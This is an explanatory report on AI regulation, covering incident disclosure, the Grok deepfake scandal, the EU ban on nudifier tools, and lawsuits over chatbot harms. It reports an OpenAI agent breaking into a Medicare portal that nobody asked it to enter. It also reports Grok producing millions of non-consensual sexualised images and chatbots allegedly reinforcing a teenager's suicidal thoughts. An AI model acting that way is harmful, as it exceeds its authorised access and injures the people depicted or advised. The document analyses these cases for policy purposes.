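In an open letter to European leaders, three policy groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain that the strictest duties in the EU's rules depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market.

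The Medicare case supports them. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion until OpenAI told it. If OpenAI had not searched its records, or had not reported what it found, the agency might still not know.

But the same case supports the view that disclosure is worth having even when nobody can fully verify it. OpenAI's email was late and went to the wrong place, yet it gave Services Australia what it needed to find and close the hole. A regulator with a small staff can't search every company's records, and a report shows it where to begin. The Hugging Face report did this for the AI Office even though the office found it inadequate, because officials could ask about what was missing. The benefit depends on having someone able to ask. New York City's department, for example, had 32 audits to start from and found one problem.

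Verification would also be harder than the letter suggests. The inspectors in Gujarat could remeasure a sample of chimneys, but serious misconduct by agents is much rarer than excess pollution. Suppose a company has records of a billion runs, 100 of which contain a break-in. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. She would do better to test the company's own search by planting 50 realistic break-ins in a copy of the records and counting how many it finds. If it found 30, she would have reason to think that a company reporting 19 real cases had missed about a dozen more.

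### Data that would settle the argument

The most useful figure would be the share of known incidents that companies reported on time. To calculate it, regulators need a list of incidents that doesn't come from the companies. Victims, security researchers and outside testing laboratories could supply one. If they independently found 15 incidents in a year, and companies had reported six of those by the deadline, the on-time rate would be 40%. If companies had reported 20 incidents altogether, and had reported incidents nobody else knew about at the same rate, the true total would be about 50.

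Companies have more reason to report an incident when the victim is likely to find out anyway, so they would probably report other incidents less often, and the 40% would be an upper estimate. A very low figure would still be strong evidence for the open letter's complaint. A high figure, such as 90%, would suggest that companies' declarations are a reasonable basis for supervision, at least for incidents that victims can detect.

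Regulators should also publish how long companies took to discover incidents, separately from how long they took to report them. In the Medicare case, discovery took up to 54 days and reporting took at least 29. If most of the delay in other cases also came before discovery, a shorter reporting deadline would achieve little, and legislators should instead require developers to monitor their agents and search their records regularly.

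The equivalent for audits is to have a second auditor, paid by someone else, repeat a random sample of them. The comptroller's review came close to this, but it rechecked the city's reading of the audits and didn't rerun the tools. Repeating the audits would show how often the first auditor missed a problem that the second found. The sample would have to include employers that say the law doesn't apply to them, since 23 of the 26 that answered the Cornell researchers said this.

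Regulators could do all of this without identifying companies or revealing security holes. California's first summary could include how late the reports were and how many incidents officials had already heard about from someone else. If it gives only the number of reports, readers will face the same difficulty as the students who searched 391 websites.

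## Who should answer for misuse: the user or the provider?

Although nobody seems to have wanted OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal, most misuse begins when a person asks an AI system for something illegal. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexual images of real women and children. X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

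On this view, the person who asks for illegal output is responsible for it. This fits the general argument for punishing harmful conduct whatever the tool, and it is somewhat persuasive. If a man uses ordinary photo-editing software to fake a nude picture of a colleague, the police don't charge the software company. Musk argued that other chatbots and digital tools could edit images the same way Grok does.

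Others think a provider shares the blame if it makes abuse easy and can foresee it. The maker of a photo editor sells a program and never learns what the customer does with it, but Grok received each request, made the picture on its company's computers, and often posted it publicly from its own account. Punishing the user doesn't stop a regulator from fining the company, so the disagreement is about whether the provider is responsible too.

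### How Grok came to undress people

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photos with Grok by typing a few words, according to an article from The Independent on Newswav. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* describes realistic images of women in tiny bikinis, in degrading poses or covered in bruises. Grok also produced images of some minors stripped to swimwear.

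The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok publicly posted over 11 days. CCDH judged 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, to be sexualised, which implies about three million across all the images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats this figure. Using the same method, CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

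Those 23,000 are 0.5% of the total, so the estimate rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter more, since it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered picture. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material. CCDH used the broader term "sexualized images", and some of the images may fall outside the criminal definition. A picture also doesn't show whether an adult in it consented. But even if the true number of images of children were half the estimate, Grok would have posted more than 1,000 a day.

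The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively, including only images of women, and still found 1.8 million sexualised images, or 41% of Grok's posts.

Musk laughed off the trend at first. On 9 January the company limited the feature to paying users, so fewer people could abuse it, but those who paid still could. On 14 January xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, restricted photo editing. It said it would block images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming any. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after that. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even when the user said the person hadn't consented.

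Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok a few days before xAI announced the wider restrictions. Britain was also threatening to block X, which led Musk to call its government "fascist" (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*). It's impossible to say which pressure worked, but xAI acted within days of the two blocks, while the British and European investigations have not produced a decision in almost a year.

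### Two investigations, still open

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes an inquiry into X that the British media regulator opened on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

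On 3 February, Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the Act didn't cover a chatbot unless it let users share content with one another, worked as a search service or could generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the company that spread the pictures but not the one that built the tool. The same day, the data protection regulator opened a separate case that does include xAI, because using somebody's photo to make a sexual image may be unlawful processing of personal data.

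Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a weakness in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding against X, but it has promised another update before the end of 2026.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X has produced and found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely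 related to it. The reports would be of little use if platforms could leave out whichever products they liked.

The Commission hadn't decided the Grok case by early December, and it may take much longer. It began investigating Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, it would issue preliminary findings on X and Grok in the autumn of 2028. A final decision would probably be challenged in court. X is already challenging a €120 million fine over its blue checkmarks, with the US Justice Department's support, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

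### What the EU has banned

The EU added a ban on sexual deepfake tools to the AI Act in the same law that postponed the duties for hiring software. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

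A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider of a general system can also break it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, so a single failure doesn't prove a breach.

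Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency does not break the ban if its image tool produces a nude by accident, but it does if it sets out to make one, even if it has to get around the tool's strong safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so it probably excludes a man who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo for his own amusement. National criminal law has to deal with him. The EU has thus put most of the responsibility under this ban on providers.

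Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), and authorities can remove a system from the market. Cooley points out that the ban, unlike the rules for hiring tools, has no exemption for systems already on sale.

### The ban applied to Grok

The January 2026 images predate the ban, so the Commission can enforce it only against what Grok does now. The January facts are still a good way to see what the ban would cover.

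Grok's purpose probably wasn't to undress people without their consent, since it is a general chatbot and X's rules forbade illegal content. It is much easier to show that this misuse was foreseeable, because "nudifier" apps had existed for years before X let users alter photos of real people by typing a sentence. The result was certainly reproducible, since Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, and nobody had to modify the software.

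xAI would also struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A small team can build a good filter, but the images suggest that this one hadn't. The company then took 11 days to put the feature behind a paywall and 16 to restrict what it could do, although victims and journalists were complaining throughout.

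X would have a much better defence based on what the pictures showed. The ban covers pictures showing genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or explicit sexual activity, but not a realistic picture of a partly undressed person whose intimate parts stay hidden. Many of the bikini pictures that started the scandal would have been outside the ban, however humiliating they were. CCDH's category of "sexualised" images includes pictures both inside and outside the ban, so nobody knows how many of the three million it would cover. Some pictures of children in swimwear might also fall outside the ban, because that part of it relies on the EU's existing definition of child sexual abuse material.

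The EU had reasons to draw the line there, since a ban on all revealing pictures could have covered a satirist's realistic image of a president in swimming trunks. But a provider can now comply even if its tool undresses people down to their underwear, which won't reassure a woman whose colleagues are passing around such a picture of her.

The Commission itself will supervise Grok on X, because it has that power over AI built into very large platforms. Under the regulation, it starts from the risk assessments and audits that the platform prepares under the DSA, and X's did not cover Grok. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate on its own, but the new ban will be harder to enforce if the Commission lets X decide what those reports cover.

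### The first day

Websites that exist to undress people in images should be the easiest targets of the EU's ban. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited ones were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main effort to comply seemed to be a box that users tick to confirm they have consent.

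According to the ban's explanatory text, a system meant for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by someone else does not demonstrate that consent.

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This doesn't quite prove a breach, since the ban protects only identifiable people. A site's operator could claim that the site would have refused a real person's photo, though it is hard to see how it could tell the difference. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators get either full access to how the sites process photos or legal permission to test them with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

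### Removal within 48 hours

American federal law applies later, once somebody publishes the image. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that look real. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

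The duty helps victims whose abuser is anonymous or made the picture with software on a home computer that no provider controls. But the victim must first find the image and request its removal, and by then others may have saved it. At January's rate, Grok would have posted about 547,000 sexualised images in 48 hours. The Act also covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so most bikini pictures fall outside it, as they do in Europe. Platforms that risk a penalty for being slow have an incentive to delete first and check later, so people can use removal requests to take down lawful pictures they dislike.

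Britain comes closest to holding both users and providers responsible. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, even if nobody publishes it. In January the government had said it would also ban companies from supplying the tools that make such images. In February it announced plans to set a 48-hour removal deadline and to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

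| | The person who wants the image | The company that offers the tool | The platform that spreads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | National criminal law; the AI Act only for deliberate professional use | AI Act ban since December 2026 | DSA duty to assess and reduce risks |
| **Britain** | Crime to create or request it | Data protection law; further rules announced in early 2026 | Online Safety Act duties |
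| **US, Take It Down Act** | Crime to publish it | No duty to prevent it | Removal within 48 hours of a request |

### What providers can do

The easiest safeguard for a provider is to set usage rules, but these achieve little unless the provider also closes the accounts of people who break them. Providers can also check who their users are, for instance by requiring proof of age or a payment card before letting them edit photos. This discourages misuse by people who count on anonymity, but it also creates a store of identity documents that criminals could steal and shuts out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

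Filters can check the request, the finished picture, or both. How much their mistakes matter depends on how common abuse is. Suppose an image service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and its filter blocks 95% of the illegal requests and 1% of the lawful ones. It blocks 950 illegal requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so 91% of the requests it blocks are lawful, perhaps from artists or from doctors preparing anatomical illustrations. If half of the requests were illegal, about 99% of the requests it blocked would be illegal. Grok in January was probably much closer to the second situation, so the risk of blocking lawful requests is a poor excuse for having done so little to prevent misuse.

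A filter can't detect from a picture whether the person in it consented. A provider can refuse to undress anyone who looks real, but this also stops adults from altering pictures of themselves. It can instead ask for proof that the person agreed, but that requires a file linking names to nude pictures, and a leak of that file would do the kind of harm the law is supposed to prevent.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that a filter misses when it checks each request separately, such as a user uploading 30 school photos in an evening or rewording a rejected request until it works. To detect these patterns, the provider has to keep and analyse records of what people do in private. The EU regulation mentions reporting and following up misuse as possible safeguards but also requires full compliance with privacy law, and it leaves providers to work out how to do both.

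Finally, a provider can restrict the release of a risky feature. xAI could have launched photo editing without letting users alter clothing, or given it to a few thousand testers first. Lawful users would have waited some weeks for the full feature. Providers apply the same methods to other kinds of misuse, such as fraud and hacking, though those harmful requests are often harder to recognise than a request to undress somebody.

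All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. At least two of the nudifier sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Alibaba can't see what happens on somebody else's server, close an account there or take the model back, and a skilled user can train away its refusals. The EU's rule partly allows for this. A provider's duties to correct misuse depend on how it released the system, and output that requires significant technical modification doesn't count against the provider. A website that builds an undressing service on Qwen is the provider of that service and has to answer for it.

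A provider's safeguards cannot stop people who run such a model at home and share the results privately, so only the criminal law can deal with them. The websites are easier to stop because they need customers. Mantzarlis found that they relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and the platform behind one site advertised on Meta. If those companies withdrew, the sites would lose much of their traffic even if the model stayed available.

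### New rules or better enforcement?

As the ban took effect, Vergnolle leaned towards enforcing Europe's existing rules rather than adding more AI regulation. The DSA already required X to look for risks like this one, and some of the images were of children, where there is least doubt that the content is illegal. If the Commission can't get results here, she argues, it has little hope in more contested areas such as disinformation.

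AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, supported the new ban because the DSA mainly addresses how platforms spread such content. A website that sends a nude picture only to the customer who ordered it isn't spreading it. The DSA's risk assessment duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the nudifier sites have far fewer. Before the ban, the AI Act required labels on deepfakes but didn't prohibit nude images of adults. Ofcom found that a similar gap in British law kept it from investigating xAI.

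Vergnolle is therefore right about Grok on X, because the Commission already had the power to act against X in January and didn't need a new law requiring a platform to consider the risks of its own chatbot. The argument is less convincing elsewhere, because the new ban fills a gap for nudifier sites and Grok's separate app. The ban may also be easier to enforce, since an authority can show that a site makes fake nude images of people without having to prove risks to society as a whole.

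But the new ban relies on the same kind of enforcement that has been slow so far. The Commission will have to judge whether Grok's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and X's lawyers can dispute that for as long as they have disputed the blue checkmarks. National authorities, many of which started late, will have to deal with most of the websites. They could begin with the nine that were online on 2 December, since those sites openly offer to remove people's clothes in images. If the sites are still online in a few months, the problem will probably be enforcement rather than the wording of the law.

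## Do lawsuits and regulators bring redress to people already harmed?

Shutting down every nudifier site would protect future victims, but it would not help a woman whose colleagues already have a fake picture of her. She needs *redress*, which can mean compensation, a correction, an explanation or an end to the practice. People harmed by AI systems mostly have to seek redress in court.

People can win redress in simple cases. In November 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and in February 2024 ordered the airline to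 pay him about C$812.

### What a claimant has to prove

Moffatt won his claim in negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and by that carelessness caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, another page of the airline's website contradicted that advice, and his loss was the difference between two fares.

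Each of these steps is harder in a more serious case. Whether a developer was careless depends on what a careful one would have done, and chatbots are so new that developers have few settled practices to be judged against. The developer can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A woman alleges in a Florida court that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

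Causation is difficult to prove because a person's actions usually come between the software and the harm. A gunman chooses to shoot, and someone who dies by suicide may have been ill before using a chatbot. Damage can also be a problem, because negligence law in many countries offers little for purely financial losses or for distress that falls short of an illness. Inés lost a chance at one job, so she would do better under discrimination law.

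Under strict *product liability*, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. But a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations may be working as well as anyone knows how to make it. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An expert might testify that the chatbot could have ended the conversation or alerted a parent, but the claimant would need the company's test results to show how well this would have worked.

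### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, was the first prominent test of product liability for a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and their former employer, Google. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn Sewell into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

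The company asked the court to dismiss the case. One of its arguments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, was that software isn't a tangible good. Another was that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. The Dispatch points out that a court at this stage assumes all the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

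She held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A complaint that the company let a 14-year-old use the app without any checks would be about design, while a complaint about a chatbot telling a boy that it loves him would be about expression.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between an app's design and its speech illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app says. The two do overlap, but an age check works the same way whatever the characters say, so a court can judge some features without judging the conversations. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the Constitution bars the government from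 requiring them. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens his argument but doesn't settle the question for chatbots.

Judge Conway added that she wasn't prepared "at this stage" to hold that a language model's output is speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, and the free-speech group FIRE considers her analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. An appeal court might well have agreed with them, which would have given companies a strong defence against claims about what their chatbots say.

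She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any company that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for whatever they do with it, and that such companies would stop offering their models to other developers. However, Garcia also alleged in her complaint that Google had originally built the underlying model, had taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app, and had employees who warned about the dangers. A company that only sells access to a model could argue that its case is different.

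No higher court ruled in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms weren't immediately available. The case formally ended in October (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Garcia's family obtained a settlement 15 months after she sued, but other families got only a preliminary ruling that judges elsewhere are free to ignore.

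### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents make similar claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

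Both accounts come from the parties' pleadings, not from court findings. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That helps the parents show that the product had a known weakness, but they would still have to prove that better safeguards would have saved their son. OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is less convincing, because a company that knows teenagers use its chatbot when they are desperate can hardly expect a contract to stop them.

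Tech Justice Law, a group that represents the alleged victims, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Courts have combined many of the cases into one proceeding, so families don't each have to argue the same points about OpenAI's safety testing.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI the same day. They mainly accuse the company of deceiving consumers by calling ChatGPT safe. They cite, among other evidence, its age rating for the app, safeguards that are easy to get around, and its unkept promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break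 reminders and protections for younger users.

Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death is the hardest part of the families' cases, and a state that proves deception doesn't have to do it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says the same approach won $942 million from Meta. But civil penalties normally go to the state. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says the eight states also want damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some want to restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values. That restriction has little to do with redress for people already harmed.

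With Florida, which sued in June, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and may well disagree.

### Collecting from a bankrupt company

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs were probably the bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying a report by 404 Media, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits destroy viable AI companies.

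A harmed person may have nobody left to collect from if the company responsible goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must register them and wait while lenders with security over the company's property are paid, then the lawyers and other costs of the bankruptcy, and then certain wages and taxes. The claimants share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

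A company called Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai app at an auction in December with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part is $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's technology. A judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

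Suppose that $15 million of this $44.7 million goes to those who are paid first, and that ordinary creditors, including injured users, have claims totaling $300 million. Those ordinary creditors would share the remaining $29.7 million and get about ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid claim of $5 million would receive $495,000. The real totals could be much better or worse for families.

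Families probably can't pursue the new owner for the old company's conduct, because the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). They can seek compensation from any insurance the company has that covers the harm, or from other defendants who can still pay, which is why the ruling on Google mattered so much to claimants. Goldman's concern about component makers is reasonable, but if component makers are never liable, a large company can supply the technology while a small one carries all the risk.

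The company's users also have an interest in the sale. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The winning bid excludes minors' accounts and associated data but includes the AI models, which Jones argues may retain what children told them. In the bankruptcy case, state attorneys general have cited a 2022 Federal Trade Commission order that required a weight-loss company to destroy models built on young children's data.

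Destroying the models would give those children a kind of redress that money can't. It would also make the app worth less to a buyer, leaving less money for families who lost a child.

### Europe's new product liability law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The national laws of the 27 member states therefore still govern fault-based claims.

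The EU's new Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers argued over whether software was a product. The new directive includes software, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Suppose that in March 2027 a small Dublin company launches a health chatbot built on a large developer's language model. Pavel, a bus driver in Brno, lists his medicines in his profile, including the blood thinner warfarin. In June an update stops the model from receiving his profile. When he asks about back pain, the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which makes serious bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. He bleeds internally, spends nine days in hospital and loses €3,000 in wages.

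The company may say that it gave Pavel information, which isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court used similar reasoning to protect a newspaper whose health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Pavel would reply that his complaint is about software that lost his list of medicines. Judge Conway drew nearly the same line between information and software in Florida, and European courts will find it just as hard to apply when a chatbot works as designed but gives bad advice.

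Next, Pavel has to make his claim plausible with evidence. His chat history and a letter from the hospital should be enough. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the June update, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the company refuses, if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed, claimants can't yet use breaches of those duties to trigger this presumption.

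Pavel must also show that the defect caused the bleeding, which warfarin can cause by itself. If ibuprofen triples the risk, two of every three bleeds among people who take both drugs wouldn't have happened without the ibuprofen, so it probably caused his. If it only doubles the risk, the chance that it caused his is 50%, and he would fail even where a court requires only "more likely than not". Many European courts require more. But under the directive, a court presumes causation once he has established a defect and his injury is typical of such a defect. The company can rebut this presumption, for example with hospital tests showing that an ulcer was already bleeding.

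If the chatbot had been too complex for Pavel to prove a defect or causation even after disclosure, the court could have presumed either or both, provided he showed that they were likely. This is the directive's most useful rule for AI cases but also the vaguest, because judges in different countries will have to decide how likely a defect or causation must be.

The company can't escape liability through its terms of service, or by arguing that the defect arose after launch, since it controlled the update. It could ask the court to reduce the award because the ibuprofen leaflet warned Pavel about warfarin. If the language model had been defective, its maker would also have been liable, and Pavel could have collected the full amount from either company, but the model never received his list of medicines. If the Dublin firm goes bankrupt, Pavel may get nothing, because the directive allows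 countries to create compensation funds for such cases but doesn't require them to.

The directive is an improvement for people like Pavel. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves, so the directive does nothing for Inés or for a household that wrongly loses its housing benefit. The withdrawn proposal might have helped them.

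### What the Federal Trade Commission adds

A regulator can demand evidence from a company before accusing it of wrongdoing. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, though it has not yet accused either company of any. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

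Harmed users are unlikely to get much money from the FTC. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of making companies repay consumers, and the remaining ways are slower and narrower. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so a family suing OpenAI can't simply ask the agency for its file.

The FTC has had more success in changing what companies do. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly matched shoppers to suspected thieves, and that staff then followed them or accused them in front of others. Rite Aid disputed this but agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and algorithms. The shoppers received no money, but the order protected later shoppers, and the FTC obtained it while the company was bankrupt.

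### Two failures in public benefits

Governments rarely go bankrupt, so people harmed by a public agency should have a better chance of being paid. In Australia and the Netherlands they did get money, but only after the ordinary safeguards had failed for years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not AI in the modern sense. It took a person's annual income from tax records, calculated the average per fortnight, and compared that with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would average A$1,000. The software treated them as if they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were unemployed, and the government demanded money back. The person then had to disprove the debt, often by finding payslips from years earlier.

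In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small mistakes in their paperwork. From 2013, the authority also used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications to check. A foreign nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but people made the harsh repayment rule.

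| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **People affected** | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents officially recognised as victims, plus their children |
| **Time until the practice ended** | Over four years, from a 2015 pilot to November 2019 | About 14 years, from 2005 to 2019 |
| **Money for victims** | Cancelled debts and A$751 million in refunds; A$112 million in a 2021 settlement; another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
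| **Consequences for those responsible** | Twelve current and former officials judged to have broken the public service's code of conduct | The cabinet resigned in January 2021; fines for the tax authority; prosecutors declined to charge it |

Individual legal challenges did little to stop either practice. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal or apply his reasoning to anyone else, and other people couldn't cite the decisions because the tribunal didn't publish them. The scheme ended only after a legal aid organisation brought a test case in the Federal Court and the government conceded. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years before reversing its position in October 2019.

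The consequences for individuals were mild. The Australian officials still in public service could be fined or demoted, but two former department heads had already left, so the finding against them carried no penalty. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023 and referred several people for further investigation. The country's anti-corruption commission declined to investigate them, then reversed its decision in 2025. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet and returned to office with a new cabinet a year later.

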